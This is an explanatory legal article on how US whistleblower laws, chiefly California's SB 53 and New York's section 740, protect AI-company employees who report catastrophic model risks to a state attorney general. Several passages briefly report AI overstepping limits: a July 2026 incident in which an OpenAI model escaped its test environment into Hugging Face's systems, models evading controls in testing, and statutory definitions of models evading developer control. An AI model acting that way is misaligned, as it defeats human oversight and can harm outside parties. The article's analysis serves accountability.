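# Whistleblower protection for AI developers' employees who report critical risks to a state attorney general

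## Why AI employees might report to a state attorney general

Whistleblower laws forbid employers from punishing workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger. In the United States, private companies are subject to various federal and state whistleblower statutes rather than a single law, and lawmakers wrote most of these statutes with industries other than artificial intelligence in mind. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects certain employees of leading AI companies who warn the state's attorney general about a catastrophic risk.

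The companies in question are frontier developers. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Foundation models are general-purpose AI models, such as those that power chatbots and coding assistants. A frontier developer is "large," and has extra duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding year. People who work at frontier developers may learn before any official does that a model gives real help to someone building a biological weapon, or that it evades its controls in testing.

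### What a whistleblower statute does

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower protections as legal safeguards against retaliation for people, generally employees, who report wrongdoing inside an organisation. A whistleblower statute specifies who is protected, what they may report, to whom they may report it, and what a court can do for them if their employer retaliates. A report that meets the first three requirements is a protected disclosure.

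A whistleblower law protects an employee only if every part of it fits the employee's case. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, for example, protects people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but only if they are government employees, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. It therefore doesn't protect an engineer at a private AI company who reports such a danger.

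Remedies matter as much as coverage, because a right deters retaliation only if employees can enforce it. Under SB 53, a judge can order a company to stop retaliating while the case is ongoing and can make it pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. Statutes also differ in how sure the employee has to be. SB 53, like many others, requires "reasonable cause to believe", which protects employees who turn out to be wrong if their belief was reasonable given the facts they had.

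All of this concerns retaliation, in which an employer punishes a worker for speaking, for example by dismissing them, demoting them or blocking a promotion. Immunity from liability is a separate protection that determines whether the employer or a prosecutor can hold the worker legally responsible for the disclosure itself.

If an engineer copies a confidential test report and sends it to the attorney general, and the company fires her for it, a law against retaliation lets her sue. If the company sues her for taking its trade secrets, or a prosecutor charges her with a crime, she needs immunity. She might argue that the company's lawsuit is retaliation, but she would be arguing this as a defendant. SB 53 bars retaliation and contracts that would stop a protected disclosure, but it doesn't grant immunity. Federal trade secret law does, for some confidential disclosures to officials and attorneys.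 For anyone who wants to send documents, a large part of the difficulty is how well that immunity fits an AI safety report.

### What a state attorney general is

Every American state has an attorney general, the state government's chief lawyer. *Common Law Powers* (Myers, 2021), a chapter for the National Association of Attorneys General, traces the office's authority to represent the state and the public back to the common law, the law made through court decisions. Statutes and constitutions have since listed many of the attorney general's powers, but the common law powers still shape the role.

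The *California Constitution* requires the state attorney general to see that state law is "uniformly and adequately enforced" and gives the office direct supervision over every district attorney and sheriff. Voters across the state elect the attorney general every four years, as the California State PTA's *The California Attorney General* explains, and the winner runs the state Department of Justice, whose divisions include criminal law, civil rights and consumer protection. An AI employee who reports to the attorney general is therefore reporting to the head of a large law enforcement agency who answers to voters, whereas the head of a specialist regulator would usually answer to whoever appointed them.

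The office can investigate, and it has broad power to sue. In *Don Wilson Builders v. Superior Court*, a 1963 decision excerpted by the legal research service Alexi, a California appeals court restated the rule that the attorney general may bring any civil action he or she considers necessary to enforce state law, preserve order or protect public rights and interests, unless the legislature has restricted that power. Protecting public rights goes beyond enforcing particular statutes, which is one reason to think the office might act on a danger that no statute mentions. A court would still need a legal ground to rule against a company.

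Why not go to Washington? Mostly because no federal agency has the general job of receiving such reports. CNA, in an explainer of 16 September 2026, found no broad federal requirement that AI developers disclose dangerous model behaviour or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm, and no incident-reporting system that would generally collect such disclosures. What federal agencies do have are powers tied to particular harms:

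- The Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.
- The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misleads consumers about the safety of its products.
- The Justice Department could apply existing fraud and computer crime statutes if it argued that a company recklessly or knowingly let its system commit an offence.

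A worrying test result may trigger none of these disclosure duties if it involves no breach, misled customer or loss to investors. An employee can still write to a federal agency about it, and SB 53 protects covered employees who do. But when the company has no duty to report, the government depends much more heavily on employees, who have no obvious federal office to write to.

Under California's SB 53, an employee can report catastrophic danger to the attorney general, the only official who can sue a large frontier developer for the act's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Companies and members of the public send reports of actual incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The act does not list journalists as protected recipients, so an employee who goes to the press must look elsewhere for protection.

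### Why insiders see the risks first

Bommasani and colleagues introduce whistleblowing by noting that nearly all public information about a frontier AI developer's practices comes from the developer, which released it by choice, to follow an industry norm, or because it had to. They cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they made public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for the measures taken against them, and 15% for the effects of models once in use.

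Those figures predate SB 53, which now requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. They also measure only public disclosure, not what a company may have told a government in private. Even with more publication, insiders are still needed, because a published summary is the company's own account, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and the people who ran the tests are best placed to notice if it is wrong.

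Timing is another reason, because some dangers first appear before release, while a model is still being evaluated or used only inside the company. Sayidali and colleagues, who advocate stronger protection, give a hypothetical example based on the July 2026 escape of an OpenAI model from its test environment into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who saw the risk beforehand and told a government body. The example is relevant even if no employee foresaw the incident, because before the escape there was no outside victim to complain and no damage for a regulator to investigate.

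Insiders can be mistaken, or can see an alarming result without knowing about the safeguards another team has built around it. That is a better reason to send reports to an office that can check them than to discourage reporting.

### From an open letter to a statute

The employees made the case themselves before any legislature acted on it. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an exit agreement that barred criticism of the company, risking nearly $2 million in vested equity. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, says in its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* that his public account of that choice started the conversations that led to an open letter.

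On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar et al., 2024). Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

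"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter, states that "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity". Many of the risks that worried its signatories were not yet regulated, so an employee who reported one would have no violation to point to. A *lawful danger* is a serious risk to the public that, as far as the employee can tell, breaks no law. Most whistleblower statutes do not protect employees who report one. Two years after the letter, Sayidali and colleagues still describe state law this way, with New York as the exception.

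The signers asked the companies to end agreements that forbid criticism over risk, create an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, support a culture of open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other processes have failed. They accepted that companies may protect their trade secrets and that employees should first use an adequate internal and official channel once one exists. But they were asking for promises, which a company can usually withdraw.

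A bill already before the California legislature would have turned part of this into law and directly addressed the letter's complaint. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would mainly have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut it down, and undergo outside audits. Section 22607 of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would also have protected an employee who told the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisors who worked on those risks, and to corporate officers.

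Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that it regulated models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to large systems even when they did something basic. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules with a firmer empirical basis. He did not mention the whistleblower section, so the veto is poor evidence that he opposed protecting employees who report lawful dangers.

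On the day he vetoed an AI safety bill, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that experts would help the state work out its approach (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Their work became the California Report of June 2025, in which Bommasani and colleagues endorsed no particular bill but named whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and public disclosure among the main ways to make AI companies more transparent. They organised their discussion of whistleblowing around who should be protected, for which disclosures, and through which channels.

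The paper comes close to the letter's position on which reports to protect. It suggests that legislators could consider covering more than legal violations, because a company might create a clear risk without breaking any law by releasing a model without following its own safety policy. Its position on who should qualify is more cautious, since including contractors would strengthen accountability but require developers to pay for extra reporting channels. The paper deliberately leaves out enforcement and the effect of non-disclosure agreements, which are much of what an employee with documents in hand would want to know about. A footnote acknowledges the omission and calls both topics essential to the design of a whistleblower policy.

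Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysed the July 2025 version of the bill and described it as narrower than SB 1047 and focused on transparency. That version protected employees and contractors generally. The version Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto, limits its new protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

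SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a release that ignores company policy, the California Report's example of a lawful danger, can now violate state law. SB 53 also protects reports of some dangers that involve no violation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, describes this as an extension of California's existing protections. But the danger must arise from a catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Sayidali and colleagues consider this threshold too high for a technology whose risks are so uncertain.

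An evaluator at a frontier developer might run tests that suggest a new model could do serious harm. She can't name a law the company has broken or say whether five people or fifty would be hurt, and her only proof is a file the company treats as secret. She would need to know whether she may report a danger that breaks no law, and whether she may give the attorney general the file to prove it.

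## How general whistleblower statutes apply to AI employees

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers reports of suspected violations of law. New York's equivalent, section 740 of the Labor Law, also covers reports of serious danger to the public, so unlike California's, it can cover an evaluator who can't name a broken law. Both statutes apply across industries, and neither mentions AI. They still matter after SB 53 because that act protects only covered employees who report catastrophic risk, and everyone else at a frontier developer has to rely on the general law.

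### What section 1102.5 protects

The California Labor Code's *Section 1102.5* (2024) forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing information if she has reasonable cause to believe that it reveals a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. She may take the information to:

- a government or law enforcement agency, which includes a state attorney general
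- a person with authority over her, or another employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the violation
- a public body that is holding an investigation, hearing or inquiry

She can choose any of these, and nothing in the section requires her to tell the company before she tells the attorney general. The section protects her whether or not reporting problems is part of her job. This matters for evaluators and safety researchers, because companies pay them to write up dangerous results. Without this rule, a company could argue that an alarming test report was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing.

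The section also protects an employee who hasn't reported anything yet if her employer retaliates because it believes she has reported or may report. A company may not adopt a policy that prevents protected disclosures, punish an employee for refusing to take part in a violation, or retaliate against her for a protected report she made in an earlier job. It also may not retaliate against an employee because a family member made a protected report. LawAI criticises SB 53 for lacking its own rule on family members, since spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The general statute partly fills that gap for reports of legal violations.

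The section does not apply to an employer's action against an employee who violates the confidentiality of trade secret information. An employee may therefore be protected when she tells the attorney general that her company broke the law, but her protection is much less certain if she attaches the confidential test report that proves it.

### Reports of what the recipient already knows

Many safety disputes begin inside the company, with a complaint to a manager who often already knows the facts. Some California courts used to hold that an employee who told such a manager about a violation had not disclosed anything. The California Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (Liu, 2023). A nightclub bartender had complained to the owner that he owed her wages for three shifts. He fired her and threatened to report her to the immigration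 authorities. When the state Labor Commissioner sued, the Court of Appeal ruled that section 1102.5 did not cover the complaint, because disclosing meant revealing something new and the owner was at least aware that he hadn't paid her.

The Supreme Court found this reading too narrow. People often "disclose" things that the recipient can already see, as when the seller of a house lists the patio on a disclosure form. In 2013 the legislature had extended the section to reports made to someone with authority to correct a violation, and a person can correct a violation they already know about. The court also worried that the narrower reading would lead to a loss of corroboration, because an employee who knew that a colleague had already reported a violation would lose her protection by backing the colleague up.

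The ruling covers reports to agencies as well as to employers. If a developer has told the state about an incident and one of its engineers thinks the company's account illegally omits the worst part, she can report the incident to the attorney general even though the office already has a record of it. Two evaluators who saw the same violation can both report it, which also makes it harder for the company to dismiss either of them as a lone disgruntled employee.

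But the court set a limit that particularly affects AI employees. The employee must actually believe that the information shows a violation, and the belief must be objectively reasonable. The court excluded disagreements that are only about discretionary decisions or policy choices, and a disagreement about whether a model is safe enough to release can easily look like one of those. An engineer who tells her manager that the company should test for another month has probably not made a protected disclosure, but she probably has if she tells him that releasing the model now would breach the safety framework that SB 53 requires the company to follow.

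### Beliefs that turn out to be wrong

A California appeals court gave employees considerable room to be wrong about the law in *Contreras v. Green Thumb Produce*, decided in December 2025. Manuel Contreras told his supervisors that the company was breaking the state's Equal Pay Act by paying him less than colleagues who did similar work. The act forbids only pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not think any of these was the reason for his lower pay, so the practice he complained about didn't violate the act. The company fired him, and a jury awarded him more than $182,000, according to the National Law Review. The trial judge then overturned the verdict on the whistleblower claim because Contreras had misunderstood the law.

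The appeals court restored it. According to Ettinger (2025), in *Employee bringing a whistleblower retaliation claim under Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*, the ruling requires the employee to have a reasonable belief, even if it proves legally incorrect. Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026) describes what made Contreras's belief reasonable. A deputy labor commissioner had told him that the company might have violated the law, and he had read the Labor Commissioner's published answers to common questions, which a layperson could easily misread. The court also noted that he had pointed to a real statute, and it distinguished his case from one in which the employee names no law.

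This helps AI employees, because the law that applies to them is often far less settled than equal pay law. An engineer who wrongly concludes that her employer breached SB 53 because she misread a definition may still be protected. But the court said that a layperson's mistake could be unreasonable in some circumstances and that a jury generally decides the question, so she may not find out whether she is protected until after a trial. A jury might expect more of a senior researcher who could have asked a lawyer than of Contreras, who had a tenth-grade education.

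### New York's protection for reports of danger

New York's section 740 protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an employer's activity, policy or practice to a supervisor or a public body. Under the text that FindLaw lists as current on 1 January 2026, the employee must reasonably believe either that the practice violates a law, rule or regulation, or that it poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Unlike section 1102.5, the statute therefore protects an employee who reports such a danger without connecting it to any law. A report to an attorney general qualifies because the definition of a public body includes any state law enforcement agency or prosecutorial office.

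The statute has worked this way only since 26 January 2022. Before the legislature amended it, an employee needed proof of an actual violation, and the violation had to endanger the public. *A Look Back on the Retroactivity of New York’s Amended Whistleblower Protection* (Trafimow and Nemon, 2025) describes how much difference the change made. In *Accettola v. He*, a federal judge applied the old wording to an employee who had raised concerns about her employer's pandemic relief loans, and she lost because the loans had nothing to do with public health. In *Spiegel v. 226 Realty*, a state appeals court applied the new wording to a dispute that also predated the amendment. That employee had complained that hotel windows had no safety bars and that flammable materials blocked a fire exit. According to the New York Appellate Digest, he could not prove an actual violation and would have lost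 under the old wording. Courts still disagree about whether the amendment applies retroactively, but it plainly applies to anyone who suffers retaliation now.

It is less clear what counts as a substantial and specific danger. In *Cueto v Jura Pentium Inc* (2025), Justice Paul Goetz of the New York County Supreme Court, which is a trial court, dismissed the claim of an employee who lost her job after complaining that her manager kept coming to the office with a persistent cough. He found the danger too speculative and saw nothing in the amendment's history to suggest that the legislature had wanted to broaden the idea of a public danger. Older decisions on that point therefore still count. They require more than speculation and generally require a threat to the public at large. Goetz contrasted the complaint with *Lawlor v Wymbs* (2023), in which an appeals court accepted that letting someone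 into a workplace unmasked early in the Covid-19 pandemic was a real danger. The *Cueto* order binds no other judge, but it is one of the few state decisions to examine the amended wording closely.

The contrast with *Lawlor* suggests how a court might treat an AI report. The employee in *Lawlor* did not have to show that anyone had caught the virus, because the hazard was well established and the exposure was real. An evaluator might meet the same standard with repeated results showing that a model gives a novice usable help with a pathogen, together with evidence of a plan to release the model without a safeguard. A general fear that the company is moving too fast would almost certainly fail. Most AI evidence falls between these two examples. A test may show that a model can do something dangerous without showing how likely anyone is to use it that way, and a judge could call the risk of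 misuse speculation.

LawAI writes that New York's protection extends to significant harm to even a single person. The statute sets no minimum number of victims, which makes it far broader than SB 53. But *Cueto* cites an appeals court ruling that an assault by a co-worker was not a danger to public health or safety. The statute probably covers a danger that could strike any member of the public, even if it would injure only one person at a time, but probably not a danger to one identified person.

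*Cueto* also shows that an employee can't establish a legal violation just by showing that the company broke its own rules. The plaintiff argued that her manager had ignored the company's health practices and public health guidelines. Goetz held that neither was a "law, rule or regulation" as section 740 defines the term. An AI employee who reports that her employer ignored an internal safety policy would therefore need a statute that makes the policy binding or have to rely on the danger itself.

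### Telling the employer first

New York's wider protection comes with a condition that California's general statute doesn't have. Before an employee reports to a public body, she must make a good faith effort to bring the practice to a supervisor's attention, and she must give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. Section 740 excuses her from this if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
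- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to destruction of evidence or other concealment
- the practice could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to someone
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows about the practice and will not correct it

The exception for imminent danger is risky to rely on, even though it looks like the natural one for AI. Unlike the exceptions for concealment, physical harm and a supervisor who won't act, it does not mention the employee's belief, so a court could require her to show that the danger was actually imminent. A company that is still testing a model and plans to release it in three months has a decent argument that the danger was not imminent.

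The exception for a supervisor who already knows is probably more useful to a safety team. Evaluators normally report alarming results to their supervisors as part of their work, so a supervisor has usually seen the results before an evaluator considers going to the attorney general. An email from the evaluator describing the danger, and a reply refusing to delay the release, would be strong evidence that she gave notice and that the supervisor did not intend to act.

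The notice rule applies only when an employee brings her own disclosure to a public body, not when she gives information to one that is already investigating the practice. An evaluator who answers questions from an attorney general's investigators therefore doesn't have to warn her manager first.

The rule lets a company fix a problem it didn't know about, and it should reduce the number of reports based on misunderstandings. The drawback is that the company learns who is worried before any official does. This can be serious in a small evaluation team, where the manager could identify the source of a later report even if the employee never signed it.

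### Former employees, contractors and outside evaluators

The 2022 amendment to Section 740 expanded the definition of an employee to include former employees, as well as natural persons who work as independent contractors to further an employer's business and are not employers. Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York* explains that the earlier wording implied that only current employees could sue, and that a company could defend itself by showing that the claimant was an independent contractor. A researcher who resigns from a New York lab and then writes to the attorney general now has a claim if the company threatens her prospects in her next job.

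California's section 1102.5 mentions only employees. LawAI reads it as excluding contractors, a serious omission in an industry that often hires outsiders to probe models for weaknesses or evaluate their safety. A contractor who works full time for one developer over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee. California makes this argument easier than most states do because its Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company shows that she is free from its control, does work outside its usual business and runs her own independent trade. But exemptions for some professional and business-to-business services weaken this presumption for specialists who evaluate AI models.

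An evaluator may instead be an employee of a separate evaluation company. Section 1102.5 forbids that company to retaliate against her, and its wording does not require that the violation she reports be her employer's. If she tells the attorney general that the developer broke the law and the evaluation company fires her to keep the developer's business, she can sue the evaluation company. She would have a harder time suing the developer. The section's definition of an employer includes a "client employer", which another part of the Labor Code defines as a business that obtains workers from a labor contractor to do work within its usual course of business. That might cover a developer that brings in a testing team. But the same definition excludes professional employees who are exempt from overtime pay, as many evaluators probably are.

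New York's Section 740 has a different gap, because it protects reports about a practice of "the employer". Under the statute's definition, a self-employed evaluator working directly for the developer can treat the developer as her employer. But an evaluation company's employee who reports the developer is reporting her employer's client, so her employer could argue that the statute doesn't apply. She might reply that her employer's decision to keep quiet about the danger was itself a dangerous practice, though it isn't clear that a court would agree.

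### One danger under both statutes

In a hypothetical case, a developer's tests show that a new model gives substantial help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, and no law forbids the developer to release such a model. The table shows how the general statutes would treat three reports to the attorney general in this case. It leaves out SB 53's separate protection for covered employees who report a catastrophic risk.

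| Who reports what | California, section 1102.5 | New York, section 740 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) An employee reports that the company publicly denied the test results | Protects her if she reasonably believes that the false statement breaks a law | Protects her on the same basis, once she has notified a supervisor or if an exception applies |
| (b) An employee reports the capability, about which the company has made no public statement | Does not protect her unless she reasonably believes that the company's conduct breaks a law | Protects her if she reasonably believes that the company's plans pose a substantial and specific danger, with the same rule on notice |
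| (c) A contracted evaluator reports the same capability | Does not protect an independent contractor; an evaluation company's employee still needs a suspected violation | Protects a self-employed contractor on the same terms as the employee in (b); doubtful for an evaluation company's employee |

In case (a), the employee in California can rely on SB 53, which prohibits a large frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models. LawAI points out that any employee can report such a statement under the general statute, including one with no responsibility for safety. The employee in New York could also cite SB 53, since section 740 counts any state's statutes as law, or cite consumer protection law.

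California law oddly treats (a) and (b) differently, even though the danger to the public is identical and the employee would use the same test results to prove her case. Her protection depends on whether the company has said something false about those results, so employees of a developer that says nothing have less protection than employees of one that lies. SB 53 reduces this problem for large frontier developers by requiring them to publish some information. Smaller developers have less to publish, so they have fewer chances to make a false statement.

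In case (b), the New York employee should describe both the capability and what the company is doing about it. Section 740 covers an activity, policy or practice, which includes a decision to release the model without a particular safeguard but not a property of the model.

### What federal securities law adds

Federal securities law protects some AI employees, but only when they report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of securities rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 covers employees of companies that have registered securities or must file public reports, and in *Lawson v. FMR* (2014) the US Supreme Court extended it to employees of those companies' private contractors. Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are listed companies. OpenAI and Anthropic were built with private investment, and the act covers such a company's employees only once it registers securities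 or takes on public reporting duties. The employee must reasonably believe that the company has committed mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or has broken a Securities and Exchange Commission rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. The act protects reports to federal agencies, members of Congress and supervisors, but doesn't list state attorneys general. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 isn't limited to listed companies, since private companies can defraud investors too, but the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects employees from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. An employee may therefore have a claim under these laws if she knows that her company misled investors about a dangerous model, but not if she knows only that the model is dangerous.

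### Recasting a lawful danger as a violation

Section 1102.5 requires a suspected violation, so a California employee worried about a lawful danger has a reason to look for a law the company may be breaking. Under *Contreras*, she can be protected even if she is wrong about the law. Several broad laws could give an employee grounds to suspect a violation involving an AI model.

Consumer deception is the most dependable of them. California's false advertising law prohibits businesses from selling products with statements they know, or should know, are untrue or misleading, and the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices nationwide. If a company advertises a model as thoroughly tested against misuse and an employee has seen it fail those tests, she can point to a specific statement, a test result that contradicts it and a familiar statute. Courts sometimes treat silence about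 a safety hazard as deception too, but those cases usually concern a hazard to the buyer, so they are a poor fit for a model that helps a customer hurt strangers.

California's Unfair Competition Law is broader. It prohibits any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice, and the state Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech Communications v. Los Angeles Cellular Telephone* (1999) that a practice can be unfair even if no other law forbids it. The statute therefore seems well suited to dangers that are otherwise lawful. An employee could argue that releasing a model with a known capacity for mass harm to beat a rival to market is unfair to the public. But California courts disagree about what "unfair" means when the victims are not business competitors. Some weigh the harm against the usefulness of the practice, while others look for a conflict with a policy that the legislature has already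 declared. The employee could cite SB 53 as evidence of such a policy, but the company would answer that the legislature chose to regulate dangerous models mainly through disclosure rather than ban them.

Public nuisance is weaker still before anyone has been harmed. California law defines a public nuisance broadly enough to include something injurious to health that affects a considerable number of people, and maintaining one can be a misdemeanour, so the employee could point to a statute. Courts have applied it to dangerous products. In *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017), an appeals court upheld the liability of paint companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing that it was hazardous. That paint was already on the walls, but an unreleased model has not yet interfered with anyone's health, so the employee would have to argue that a threatened nuisance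 is enough.

Narrower laws may fit particular facts better. New York's attorney general has issued an alert inviting AI companies' workers to report, and a law firm article on Mondaq lists the laws it identifies as grounds for action against the companies. New York's SHIELD Act requires companies to keep reasonable safeguards for personal data, so an employee who finds that a coding agent can reach customer records may be able to report a violation as well as a danger. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits unauthorised access to computers. It could apply if a model breaks into another company's systems, but the act generally requires intentional conduct, and a developer would say that it never intended the break-in.

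An employee can rely on any of these only if she holds the belief when she reports. *Kolla's* excludes people who do not believe that they are disclosing a violation, so a theory that her lawyer finds after the company has fired her comes too late. It would help her to name the law in the report and explain why the facts seem to breach it. It would also help to get advice from a lawyer or an agency beforehand, since what an official told Contreras was part of what made his mistake reasonable. But some employees will honestly conclude that the law allows their company to release a model that they think could kill people. Section 1102.5 does not protect them if they report that danger to the attorney general, however good their evidence.

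## What California's frontier AI law adds

SB 53 protects some employees whom section 1102.5 leaves out. It added a chapter to the Labor Code, sections 1107 to 1107.2, that lets certain employees of frontier developers report a catastrophic danger even if the company has broken no law.

### Two tiers of protection

Section 1107.1, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces with the rest of the act, forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for certain reports. A covered employee is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone. She must have reasonable cause to believe that her information shows one of two things:

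- a catastrophic risk from the developer's work puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger"
- the developer has violated SB 53's transparency rules

Other employees can rely only on section 1102.5, which SB 53 expressly preserves their right to use to report violations of the act. An accountant at a frontier developer who learns that managers hid a critical safety incident from the state is therefore protected if she tells the attorney general. But if the company has broken no rule, neither law protects her for reporting that a new model could help someone kill thousands of people.

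Section 1102.5 already largely gave covered employees the right to report violations. California's frontier AI law mainly adds a right to report dangers that don't violate any law and a ban on contracts that would stop these employees from reporting.

### Which companies the act covers

The chapter binds only frontier developers, and an employee may not know whether she works for one. The threshold of 10^26 operations includes the original training run, fine-tuning and other later training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run intended to use that much computing. Outsiders often can't check whether a company qualifies, because many companies don't publish how much computing they use.

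On 26 January 2026, LawAI counted two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and classed only OpenAI as large. That count was a minimum, and it can only grow under the current definition, because a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer. xAI may well be large too, because the act includes the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk also controls SpaceX.

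*SB 53*, an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 11 September 2025, quotes a letter in which Anthropic described itself as a frontier AI developer and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as other frontier labs. This does not prove that any particular company had passed the computing threshold, but the makers of the leading models very likely had by October 2026.

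Two required disclosures can help employees tell whether the law covers them. A large frontier developer must publish on its website a "frontier AI framework", a document on how it manages catastrophic risk, and every frontier developer must tell its covered employees about their rights.

### Who counts as a covered employee

An evaluator who tests whether models can help with biological weapons is almost certainly covered, but it is unclear how far the definition extends beyond the safety team. LawAI describes a broad reading that would include anyone who works on information security, because one kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A narrow reading would include only people who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI thinks the wording probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but that a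 court may have to decide.

The act helps employees somewhat here by instructing courts to interpret it liberally in line with its purposes. But a product engineer who finds alarming logs by chance would still struggle to show that handling the risk they reveal was part of her job.

Contractors have less protection than employees. The Assembly committee's analysis states that outside red-teamers (people hired to attack a model and find its weaknesses) and auditors have no protection under the chapter after legislators removed contractors from the bill. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) still advises developers to check their contractors' practices, because California defines employees and joint employers broadly. That may help contractors who legally count as employees, but an independent red-teamer has a weak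 claim to protection because legislators deliberately excluded contractors.

### Violations an insider can report

The act's transparency rules determine much of what people outside the safety team may disclose. The table lists the main ones.

| What the developer must do | Which developers | What an employee might report |
|---|---|---|
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or how it manages that risk | All frontier developers | The company denied a capability that its own tests had found |
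| Report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Managers decided to keep an incident quiet |
| Publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones must summarise their catastrophic risk assessments | The summary leaves out an assessment that went badly |
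| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it, and justify any material change within 30 days | Large frontier developers | The company skipped a safety review that its framework promises |
| Send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, normally every three months | Large frontier developers | The company stopped sending them |

The rule against false statements exempts statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An employee who reports a false statement should therefore explain what the company knew when it made the statement.

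The duty to follow the framework could be the most useful of these rules, but its value depends on what the company has written. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the developer sets danger thresholds and secures unreleased models, but it sets no safety standard for any of them. Employees have a clear violation to report if the company breaks a firm promise to withhold a model that crosses a stated threshold, but very little to report if it promised only to "consider appropriate measures."

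The act does not require a developer to tell the state about a specific catastrophic risk as soon as testing reveals it, or to hold back the model. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, object that this leaves employees to report concrete dangers at the risk of their careers. They are right that the act requires no immediate warning, although large developers must include the results of their risk assessments in their published summaries. They hope the Office of Emergency Services will shift the burden back to developers by prescribing detailed assessments, but the act gives the office no express power to do so. The office sets up the reporting systems and may accept compliance with equivalent federal rules.

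### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Under section 1107, a risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material and if a frontier developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a foundation model, could contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

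- gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activity, and from harm involving a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. It also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count towards the $1 billion.

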